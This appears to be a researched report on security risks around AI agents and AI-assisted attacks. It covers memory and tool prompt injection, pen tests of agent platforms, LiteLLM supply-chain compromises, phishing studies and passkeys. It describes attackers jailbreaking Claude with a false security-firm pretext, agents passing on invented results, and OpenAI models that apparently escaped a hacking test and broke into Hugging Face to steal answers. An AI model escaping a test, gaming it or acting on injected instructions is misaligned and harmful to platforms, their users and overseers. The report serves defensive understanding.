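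Platforms can also rely on outdated permission checks. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support system checks a scheduling tool's permissions only at startup. An attacker who later takes over the tool uses the old approval to reach account data, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

### Memory, other agents and shared services

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a customer's preferences or the outcome of an earlier task. An injection that gets into those notes can take effect long after the conversation in which it arrived. Chu illustrates this with a hypothetical help desk. A customer uploads a receipt containing tiny text that tells the agent to remember to approve certain large refunds without checking them. The agent saves this instruction and answers the customer normally. Six weeks later, someone requests a $2,000 refund, and the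 agent looks up its notes and pays. The logs show an ordinary complaint and then an ordinary refund, so a monitor that examines one session at a time is unlikely to detect the attack.

Such notes are easy to plant in laboratory tests. Chu cites the MINJA attack, which got false records into an agent's memory 98.2% of the time using only normal queries. That figure counts stored records, which the agent may never act on. A related experiment targeted the document collections that agents search for facts. Planting five documents among more than 10,000 produced the attackers' chosen answer over 90% of the time, because the search ranks documents by relevance, not trustworthiness. These experiments predate today's leading models, but the attacks mainly exploit how agents store and look up text.

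Agents also pass errors and attacks to one another. If one agent accepts everything a second one tells it, an attacker who controls the second has some control over the first. The help desk's agent might pass the false refund rule to a billing agent, which would treat it as a message from another agent rather than text from a customer's receipt. Problems can also start without an attacker. The Australian agency and its partners describe a group of agents that overload their own system by repeatedly handing vague tasks back and forth. Some then return invented results, which others accept as true, and amid these errors one agent selects a malicious tool.

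Platforms usually give each task its own sandbox, but the sandboxes still share services for storage, logging and access to models. A fault in any of these services can undo the separation. In March 2026, the LiteLLM project, whose gateway program holds keys for many model providers, reported that its records of safety checks could include users' keys in readable form. Anyone allowed to view certain logs could therefore collect keys from requests that the platform had otherwise kept separate.

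### What penetration testers found in commercial systems

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies with security reviews build more secure agents than the open-source ones that outsiders can easily examine. In 2025, the team at IBM Research attacked two proprietary systems with the owners' knowledge: an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes fixes, and a service on which customers build and publish their own chat agents.

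Anyone who could file a bug report could influence the GitHub assistant. It often accepted false reports even when the code contradicted them, and could then recommend a harmful repair. In both systems, the testers ran their own code on the platform's servers. The agent-building service's model identified one piece of the testers' code as possibly unsafe but still ran it. Both systems also had weak isolation and allowed outgoing connections to any address, which would let an intruder send stolen data out. From inside the GitHub assistant's container, the testers could reach stored copies of other customers' repositories. On the agent-building service, they found internal certificates and data left behind by earlier sessions.

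The study tested only two systems, so finding these faults in both is weak evidence of how common they are across the industry, but it helps explain why the safeguards failed. The GitHub assistant's developers assumed that a repository owner who tagged a report for the assistant had consented to whatever followed. But the testers could include instructions in the report that the assistant read and the owner could not see on the page. The developers had also limited the assistant to a list of approved commands, but some of these could do much more than intended. Finally, they relied on the monitoring already in place for the company's other cloud software, but it raised no alarm because the activity came from one of the company's own trusted services.

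In February 2026, Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw's design and found many more protections than before, including access lists for users, tools and sessions. But the rules for which list overrides which are complicated, so an owner can easily write a policy that permits more than they intended. An automatic audit would not catch that mistake, since the policy is valid. OpenClaw also usually runs with its owner's full rights, and its main session is not sandboxed by default, so an injected instruction could in theory make it switch off its own protections.

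### Which parts of an agent researchers have studied

Chu sorted 116 research papers from 2021 to April 2026 by the part of an agent system they cover. Some papers cover several parts or kinds of attack, so the total below is 144.

| Layer | What it covers | Assignments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The trained model | 32 | 22% |
| Cognitive | Planning and reasoning | 22 | 15% |
| Memory | Stored notes and searchable documents | 25 | 17% |
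| Tool execution | Use of tools and what they return | 27 | 19% |
| Coordination | Messages between agents | 15 | 10% |
| Ecosystem | Packages, connectors and model files | 12 | 8% |
| Governance | Logs, oversight and accountability | 11 | 8% |

Nearly three quarters of the assignments concern the first four layers, which belong to a single agent. Chu also sorted the papers by how long an attack takes to do harm, and about 73% of the assignments concern harm within a single session. Only 9 of the 144 assignments (6%) combine one of the last three layers with slower harm, such as a planted component that stays inactive until triggered. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests for attacks that cross sessions, so developers have no common test to show that they have reduced them.

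Chu did all the sorting, and no second person checked it. The search also left out most vendor advisories and security conference talks, where supply-chain attacks often come to light, so practitioners probably know more about the ecosystem layer than the table suggests. The gap in academic research may be wider than it looks, because Chu relaxed the inclusion criteria for recent papers on neglected areas. Chu considers the neglected attacks the most severe, but a count of papers doesn't measure severity.

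### LiteLLM, one library inside many platforms

Attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM twice in 2026. Many developers install LiteLLM without choosing to, because other programs depend on it. Trend Micro notes that these programs range from simple scripts to advanced coding agents.

The March attack began with Trivy, a security tool that scans software for flaws. Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* reports that on 28 February an automated program stole an access token from the Trivy project. The company that maintains Trivy repaired the obvious damage but left some access open. Three weeks later, a group known as TeamPCP used that access to begin moving through five software distribution systems in five days, using credentials stolen at each stage to enter the next.

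LiteLLM's developers used Trivy, and the attackers obtained the token the developers used to publish new versions. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index where programmers download Python libraries. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the malicious code ran on installation, gathered credentials and sent them to an outside server. Those credentials could let the attackers take over more packages and keep spreading the attack.

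Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the attack, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). A plugin for his coding tool had installed LiteLLM on his machine. Because of a mistake, the malicious code kept starting copies of itself until the machine stopped responding. Without that mistake, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

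Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM (2026) said that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, and InfoQ reports over 40,000 downloads. PyPI, which runs the index, counted more than 119,000 downloads over 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably more accurate, because LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or about 68,000 in 40 minutes, which makes 119,000 downloads in that time unlikely. At the normal rate, there would be about 258,000 installations over PyPI's longer period. PyPI concluded that 40–50% of all installations fetched the newest version, while the rest were "pinned" to a particular older one. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), users of its official container image were not affected because the image pins the libraries it uses.

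Download counts are a poor measure of how many victims an attack had, because one company's automatic build system may download the same package hundreds of times, and some downloads go to empty test machines with nothing to steal. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that the March versions may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. This figure is an estimate of possible exposure, not a count of confirmed thefts. The campaign did not specifically target AI companies, but Trend Micro describes AI gateways as valuable collateral because of the keys they hold.

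LiteLLM's developers then rebuilt their release system with isolated environments and stricter checks, but this did not prevent the second attack. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that in May the company accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool that runs its AI agents. Staff removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and take a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories.

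Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, count three stolen GitHub tokens. According to Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, the attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published the result. The signature was genuine, but it showed only that the package came from that system. Requiring approval also gives little protection if the attacker holds a token that can grant it.

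The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

PyPI recommends waiting before installing new versions, which would have protected users in both cases. Programmers can set their tools to ignore any version less than, say, three days old, since malicious versions are often found and removed by then. However, the delay also holds back urgent fixes unless security updates are exempt. It could also make attacks harder to discover. The March attack was found because it crashed the computer of someone who had installed it, so if everyone waited, discovery would depend entirely on the researchers who scan new packages.

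### Old faults or new ones?

Eykholt and colleagues argue that many weaknesses in agents are already familiar from older software. The Australian agency and its partners advise organisations to handle AI security within their ordinary security work, because AI systems run on the same machines and networks as their other software. Yang and colleagues call the risks in AI infrastructure "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence", although they regard poisoned tool descriptions as new.

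One way to decide whether a weakness is new is to ask whether a known remedy would remove it. For many of the findings, one would. LiteLLM could have cancelled the exposed key, the two commercial systems could have restricted outgoing connections and cleared their storage between sessions, and the purchasing agent could have had narrower permissions. Some of the flaws are of even older types. In 2026, LiteLLM announced fixes for a login bypass and for an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks users' keys.

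No known remedy eliminates prompt injection. Limiting what an agent can do reduces the damage, but the agent still reads text from strangers and may follow instructions in it. Poisoned tool descriptions and memories exploit the same weakness. It also causes some of the problems with skills, because a skill's effect depends on how a model interprets it. Pirch and colleagues similarly think that established methods from operating systems would fix many of the weaknesses they found, but that some abilities of agents remain "insecure by design".

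The confused deputy problem falls between the two. The old remedies of narrowing permissions and checking who actually made a request help. But an agent that handles many kinds of requests for many people needs broad access to be useful, and injected text can make an outsider's request look like a step in a legitimate task.

Reported flaws in AI agents rose in 2025, but the count is imprecise. Girnus and colleagues, who work for the security vendor Trend Micro, found 2,130 newly disclosed AI-related flaws that year, up 34.6% from 2024. Those in agents rose from 74 to 263. However, about half of their full collection concerns GPUs and other hardware rather than agents. The categories also overlap, and the language model that did part of the sorting seems to have made mistakes. The team lists 102 flaws in MCP servers, of which 95 date from 2025 and none from 2024. The other seven must therefore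 date from 2023 or earlier, before Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024.

Only 664 of the 6,086 flaws in the collection have a recorded type. Among these, the ten most common types are all older than language models. The most common is cross-site scripting, which inserts code into a web page that other people view. This seems to support the view that agents mostly have old faults, but the databases mainly list faults in particular versions of particular products. A weakness that all current models share and no update removes fits poorly into such a list. Ray's missing login also fit poorly, because its makers said it was part of the design.

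## How much does AI strengthen social engineering?

The October attack on LiteLLM began with a key that the company had published by accident. An attacker who finds no such key can try to trick someone into handing one over, which is called social engineering. The most common form is phishing, in which a message impersonates someone the recipient trusts and leads to a fake login page or a harmful file. Spear phishing is tailored to its recipient.

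AI can strengthen social engineering by making each attempt more likely to work, or by making attempts cheaper so that an attacker makes more of them. If an attacker spends a budget *B* on messages that cost *c* each and succeed with probability *p*, the expected number of victims is *Bp/c*. Most public claims about AI phishing concern *p*, but the evidence that AI lowers *c* is much stronger than the evidence that it raises *p*.

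### Which steps AI changes

To write a convincing message to a data-centre administrator, an attacker first researches her work, her colleagues and the services she uses. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) timed this work on four targets. Collecting the information by hand took an average of 23 minutes, and writing the email took 10 more. The study's automated tool, which used language models to search the web and write the message, did both for about four cents. It found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

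Language models also write fluently in many languages, so poor spelling is no longer a reliable warning sign, and a gang can target countries where none of its members speak the language.

Voice-cloning software imitates a particular person from recordings, and similar software produces video of a face. Executives and conference speakers have often published plenty of material that can be copied. The FBI says scammers use AI to make fake social profiles, cloned voices, identity documents and video, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

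AI can also keep a conversation going by answering the recipient's doubts, either in writing or by phone with a synthetic voice. There is little evidence on how well this works, because the main experiments stop when the recipient clicks a link.

Ordinary phishing emails already cost so little to send that AI has little room to increase their volume. Microsoft counted 8.3 billion of them in the first quarter of 2026 (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Flagged 8.3B Phishing Emails in Q1 as QR Codes, CAPTCHAs Rise*) and 7.6 billion in the second (KnowBe4, *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026*). A police operation against a large phishing service in March may partly explain the fall. AI is more likely to increase the number of tailored messages and calls, which used to require a person's time.

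### Where "54% against 12%" comes from

The most quoted figures on AI phishing come from an experiment by Heiding and colleagues on 101 people, recruited mainly around universities. The volunteers stated their affiliation and field and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The team randomly divided them into four groups of about 25 and recorded who clicked the emailed link.

| Email | How the team tailored it | Clicked |
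|---|---|---|
| Control | Reworked spam that mentioned a research seminar | 12% |
| Human experts | One email for the whole group, offering research work | 54% |
| AI, fully automated | A separate email for each person, based on public information | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | The same, with a person checking each email | 56% |

The gap between 12% and 54% measures the advantage of a relevant message over something close to spam, not the advantage of AI, because the human experts achieved the same result with a single email for everyone. AI changed the labour involved. The groups were also very small, so 12% is about three people and 54% is 13 or 14. A 95% confidence interval around the 54% runs from roughly 35% to 71%, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between AI and the experts.

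Other publications have repeated these numbers with less and less context. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2025) compared 54% for AI-automated emails with 12% for "standard attempts". The paragraph cited only the experiment by Heiding and colleagues. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* then attributed the figures to Microsoft's report. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) presented them as click rates that "we are seeing" in phishing operations and named no study. It also called the change a 450% increase, but the increase from 12% to 54% is 350%.

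The experiment's journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same 101 people, so it is not a second confirmation. Microsoft may have its own data that support the finding, but its identical figures almost certainly come from about 50 volunteers, half of whom received the control email. The frequently quoted claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable comes from an economic model in the same study, not from a measurement of criminals' income.

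### A larger experiment

Researchers seldom send personalised phishing to people who haven't volunteered. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), for example, asked participants to rate how suspicious emails looked, because testing them on real targets raised ethical concerns. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by emailing 7,741 staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig, in Germany, as part of the university's regular phishing exercises.

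| Email | Recipients | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised, researched and written by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised, written by a security researcher | 100 | 24.2% |

AI gave generic emails no advantage. Personalisation helped, but the human researcher got 2.4 times as many clicks per email as the AI did from the same sources. The researcher had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write each email.

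Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, which probably overstates the effect. The AI could write personal emails only to people with information online, while most recipients of the generic emails had none. The team also sent generic emails to about 600 people with information online, who clicked on about 5% of the human-written emails and 7% of the AI-written ones. Compared with this group, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

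Other features of the experiment probably lowered the AI's score. The university had warned its staff of an exercise a week earlier. The team also used small open models that could run on one GPU, and a brief trial with ChatGPT produced better profiles. An attacker with a leading model from late 2026 would probably do better than 10%. Such a model could well outperform a researcher who has only seven minutes per email, so the researcher's 24.2% may not be the upper bound that Czybik and colleagues take it to be.

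Comparisons between AI and skilled people have had mixed results, and the topic of the email and the choice of recipients probably account for much of the variation. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with 112 people in which AI emails reached click rates of up to 44% and human-written ones up to 79%. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a university in which AI matched professional writers. That paper also notes that a click is often not enough to compromise a computer, because other protections check links and block automatic downloads.

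The evidence that AI makes phishing faster and cheaper is clearer. The researcher in Braunschweig needed 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails, which produced 24 clicks. The AI system took about 45 seconds per email on one GPU, so in the same time it could have written about 930, for about three cents each. At a click rate of 10%, these would produce 93 clicks, almost four times as many as the researcher's emails, even though each was less persuasive. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) had already estimated that an attacker using a language model would pay $0.34 for a tailored email and $0.25 for an ordinary one, a difference small enough that the attacker would have little reason to send ordinary ones.

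This advantage depends on having many targets. Someone who wants to deceive fifty particular administrators could write to them all by hand in about six hours, at seven minutes each, and any serious group can spare that time. Quick personalisation therefore helps criminals who target many people more than it helps a spy targeting one data-centre company. The spy still benefits, because a fifth or tenth attempt on the same person takes almost no effort.

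### What loss figures and incident reports can attribute to AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. PPC Land reports 22,364 such complaints, about 2% of the roughly one million total, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion total.

These figures depend on what victims noticed. Someone who receives a well-written email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, and the FBI says its figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for losses to frauds in which criminals used AI, but AI may have caused less than that amount, since some victims would have paid anyway. About 70% of the money went to investment scams, which are weak evidence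 about break-ins at data centres.

Incident reports usually record how an attacker got in, but not whether a person or an AI wrote the message. In Microsoft's 2025 report, ClickFix was the most common entry route in alerts from one of the company's monitoring teams, at 47%, followed by phishing at 35%. In a ClickFix attack, attackers use a fake error message or job application to persuade a user to run a harmful command on their own computer. Microsoft's incident-response team, which investigates break-ins, attributed only 10% of its cases to social engineering and 6% to phishing. The share of attacks that involve deception therefore depends on which cases are counted, and neither set of figures separates out AI.

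In the same report, Microsoft classifies more than 97% of identity attacks as attempts to guess passwords, which require no lure. This casts doubt on its suggestion that a 32% rise in identity attacks in early 2025 may reflect AI-written lures.

### Deception that works without AI

Several social engineering methods succeed with little or no AI. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, using fixed email templates. A message about an Outlook password caught 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change to the vacation policy caught 30.8%. This seventeenfold difference between templates was far larger than the difference AI personalisation made in Braunschweig.

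Criminals can also rent phishing tools they lack. Microsoft's 2026 article describes Tycoon2FA, a subscription service that sent tens of millions of phishing emails a month and has been linked to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations since 2023. At its peak, it accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked. Its main attraction was that it could intercept logins, which doesn't depend on how well the emails are written. Microsoft also finds that when attackers use AI, a person typically still runs the campaign.

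AI probably mattered more in the fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm, in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected phishing. He then joined a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The call overcame his doubts, and he transferred about $25 million. Before AI, fraudsters would have struggled to imitate several of his colleagues on a video call. But the fraud also relied on a payment process that let one deceived employee send the money.

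### One person can open many sites

In September 2023, attackers broke into the casino company MGM Resorts, reportedly by phoning its IT help desk and posing as an employee. The attack disrupted hotels and casinos across the United States, and Heiding and colleagues put its cost at $100 million. Public accounts do not mention a cloned voice. A help desk is a useful target because it can reset almost any employee's login, including those of the administrators of the company's control plane.

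Software maintainers have a similar reach. In September 2025, a maintainer of popular JavaScript libraries followed the instructions in a fake email from npm, the index that distributes them, to renew his login security. The attackers then used his account to publish malicious versions of 18 packages that together were normally downloaded more than two billion times a week.

Suppose that 50 administrators can each open all of a company's sites, and that a determined campaign has a 5% chance of deceiving any one of them. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one administrator is deceived is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Halving the individual chance to 2.5% lowers this to 72%. To get the overall chance below 10%, the company would have to reduce the individual chance to about 0.2%.

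Reducing the number of administrators works better. With five instead of 50, the chance that at least one is fooled, at the original 5% rate, is 23%. Like real sites, administrators are not fully independent. A lure that fools one may fool them all, but the first person to report a suspicious message can warn the others. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the university experiment, advises organisations to assume that some accounts will be compromised and to limit the damage an intruder can do with them.

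### Training and filters

The hospital trial that Ho and colleagues analysed was designed mainly to test training. The data covered 19,789 employees, each randomly assigned to a control group or one of four kinds of training. Employees who clicked a link in a simulated phishing email immediately saw a lesson if they were in a training group, or an error page if they were in the control group. Across the ten emails, the trained groups' failure rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

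Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. Only those who clicked saw a lesson, so the lessons reached few people at a time, and more than half of the lesson pages stayed open for less than ten seconds. People who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click in later tests, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues also found no link between how recently someone had taken the hospital's annual security course and how likely they were to click.

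If training took the same 1.7 percentage points off each administrator's 5% risk, the chance of at least one successful attack among 50 administrators would fall from 92% to 81%. Training may have other benefits, such as faster reporting, which this trial did not measure.

AI can also help to filter email. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough for practical use. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. If a second filter wrongly stopped 0.1% of the rest, it would hold back about 15,000 emails a month. Filters can also miss phishing emails. In Braunschweig, the university's commercial filter flagged only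 one of 3,949 when the team tested it.

### Why a passkey fails on a false site

Many companies ask for a password and a short code from the user's phone. A fake site can defeat this by asking for both and passing them to the real site within seconds. The real site then issues a session token, which shows that the user has logged in, and the attacker keeps it. Tycoon2FA worked this way, and the stolen tokens could still work even after the victim changed the password.

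A passkey replaces the password and code with a pair of linked cryptographic keys. When an administrator registers one with her cloud provider, her device creates the pair for that provider's web address. The provider stores the public key, while the private key stays on the device or in an encrypted backup. Each login then takes four steps:

1. The provider sends a random number, called a challenge.
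2. The browser checks the address of the page and looks only for passkeys registered to that address.
3. The administrator unlocks the device, for example with a fingerprint, and the device signs the challenge along with a record of the address.
4. The provider checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the address is its own.

On a false site, the second step fails because the device has no passkey for that address, even if the site looks just like the real one. An attacker can't get around this by relaying a challenge from the real provider, since any signature made on the false site would contain the wrong address. The administrator also has no code to type or read out, so even a perfect imitation of her manager's voice couldn't get one from her. Microsoft (2026) counts passkeys among the best safeguards against attacks.

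Passkeys protect only the logins that use them. If the provider still accepts a password and code, a phishing site can ask for those instead. Attackers can also persuade a user to approve the attacker's device on the genuine login page, where the passkey works normally. Microsoft calls this device code phishing and saw a marked increase in 2025. Malware on an administrator's computer, perhaps installed through ClickFix, can also steal the session token after the administrator logs in.

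### Account recovery, call-backs and second approvals

Account recovery is harder to secure. Employees lose the phones that hold their passkeys, so a company needs a way to let them back in. If the help desk will register a new passkey for anyone who sounds right and knows a few personal details, an attacker can call the help desk instead of setting up a fake login site. Voice cloning makes this easier, and so does automated research, because the answers to common security questions may be online.

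In a call-back, the help desk hangs up and calls the employee on a number the company recorded before the request, so nobody has to judge whether a voice is genuine. The check fails if the attacker has taken over the number or already persuaded someone to change the company's records, so a change of number needs its own check and a waiting period. Administrators can avoid most account recoveries by registering a spare hardware key and locking it away. A company can require those who lose both keys to appear in person.

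Calling the finance chief on a known number would probably have exposed the Arup fraud. A second approver would have helped only if they had checked independently, because anyone on the same video call would have seen the same fake faces.

The protection from two-person approval also depends on who may approve. Suppose each of the 50 administrators still has a 5% chance of being fooled, and every major change needs a second person's approval. If any administrator can approve any other's request, an attacker needs to fool any two of the 50 and still has a 72% chance of doing so. If one of two designated people outside the group must approve, and each is as easy to fool as an administrator, the chance falls to 9%. Two approvers may be too few to cover nights and holidays, but adding more weakens the protection, and with ten the chance rises to 37%.

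## What changes when AI agents carry out the intrusion?

An attacker who gets a login by fooling an administrator still has to learn the network, gain more rights, move between machines and find something worth taking. Skilled people used to do most of this by hand, so a shortage of them limited how many intrusions a group could run at once. Agents can now do much of this work. In a 2025 espionage campaign, people made decisions and agents carried out the steps between them. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, agents attacked without anyone telling them to.

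### The stages of an intrusion

| Stage | What the intruder does | What AI mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Finds the target's machines, software and staff | Breadth: one operator can study many targets at once |
| Entry | Uses a flaw, a stolen credential or a deceived employee | Skill: the model writes or adapts the attack code |
| Gaining rights | Turns limited access into administrator access | Skill and speed: it reads unfamiliar configurations and tries many options |
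| Lateral movement | Uses stolen credentials to reach other machines | Speed: it tests each credential against each system |
| Collection | Finds and copies valuable data | Speed: it sorts large amounts of data by value |

Attackers also try to avoid detection at every stage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents watched for security products that recognised its malware, then rebuilt the malware until those products no longer recognised it. One criminal's system downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials left in the code. In another intrusion, the attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what attackers usually do with AI.

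*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 69% developed tools such as malware, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used the model for lateral movement. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

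Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that rise. Their risk score also gives heavy weight to activities such as lateral movement, so the finding that high-scoring accounts do more of it partly reflects how the score is calculated. The sample covers only people who used one company's models, got caught and left enough detail to classify.

### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

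In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

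People chose the targets and built a framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks for copies of Claude. The agents mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote attack code, tested stolen credentials and sorted the data they found. They sought human approval before exploiting a flaw, using credentials on sensitive systems or carrying out the final theft of data. Anthropic estimates that people made decisions at perhaps four to six points per campaign and that AI did 80–90% of the work.

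Two worked examples in the full report illustrate how Claude and people divided the work. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes. People accounted for about 3–5% of the time in these examples. This share doesn't measure how much the campaign depended on them, since a few minutes spent choosing the right target may matter more than hours of scanning.

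The attackers got past Claude's training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Each task also looked harmless by itself. But Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results.

Several specialists doubt that the operation was as autonomous as Anthropic suggested. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa calls it a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions, and thinks existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao, a data science lecturer, finds many of the details plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, an adjunct professor at Columbia and New York University, considers the attacks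 trivial but worries that AI largely coordinated them. According to The Stack, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

These doubts are hard to settle because Anthropic's report names no victims and includes no technical traces that outsiders could look for in their own logs. The company also corrected its announcement a day later, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The 80–90% figure is best treated as one company's estimate. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that every type of attacker it investigated had since adopted the same approach, but this claim also comes from Anthropic alone. The Hugging Face case is better documented, because the victim and the developer of the attacking models both published accounts.

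### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face lets anyone upload datasets, which its servers process automatically. This processing pipeline is therefore exposed in much the same way as an agent that reads strangers' text. On Saturday 11 July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit flaws in the pipeline, obtain credentials and run code on the company's servers. The intruder gained administrator rights on at least one machine, collected more credentials and used them to enter several internal clusters.

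An old mistake made this much easier. A set-up error had given a shared account full administrator rights, so one stolen credential opened several clusters at once, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a conference talk by OpenAI that the intruder went from running code in one place to administrator control of multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

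The attackers were OpenAI models that had left a test environment. The test measured their ability to find and exploit software flaws, and Hugging Face believes they broke in to steal the answers.

Hugging Face published its first account on 16 July and a fuller one, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to the summary of the second account, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the intrusion involved about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The first two days were mostly preparation outside the company. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds on average.

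The only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from hacking tests. It also read some records of search queries. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, its agents also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or applications. The intruder could have changed source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes, and the company's published packages matched their expected digital fingerprints.

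The company's detection system, which uses a language model to sort through security logs, flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals, but it did so late. Noze reports that several security tools had detected something during the attack, but nothing combined their signals or raised the priority of the alerts in time. Staff cut off the intruder's network access on Monday 13 July. As one of its repairs, the company changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had helped the intruder.

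Hugging Face also closed the flaws in the pipeline, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their own access tokens.

Hugging Face had to work out what the intruder had taken to know which credentials to cancel. At one minute per action, a person would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to review the 17,600 actions. Hugging Face used AI agents and finished in hours. The agents also helped because the intruder had disguised its traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that turned up after decoding.

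### What each company knew, and when

| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocks out an internal service. Investigators find unauthorised administrator access and take the service offline | |
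| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | | The intrusion takes place, and staff cut it off on the 13th |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | A new alert reports unusual activity involving internal accounts | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and gets in touch | Replies that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion |
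| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |

The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, which had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection only because both companies were trying to cancel the same credentials. In the first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alert, but Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion a week earlier.

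### An alert without a duty to stop

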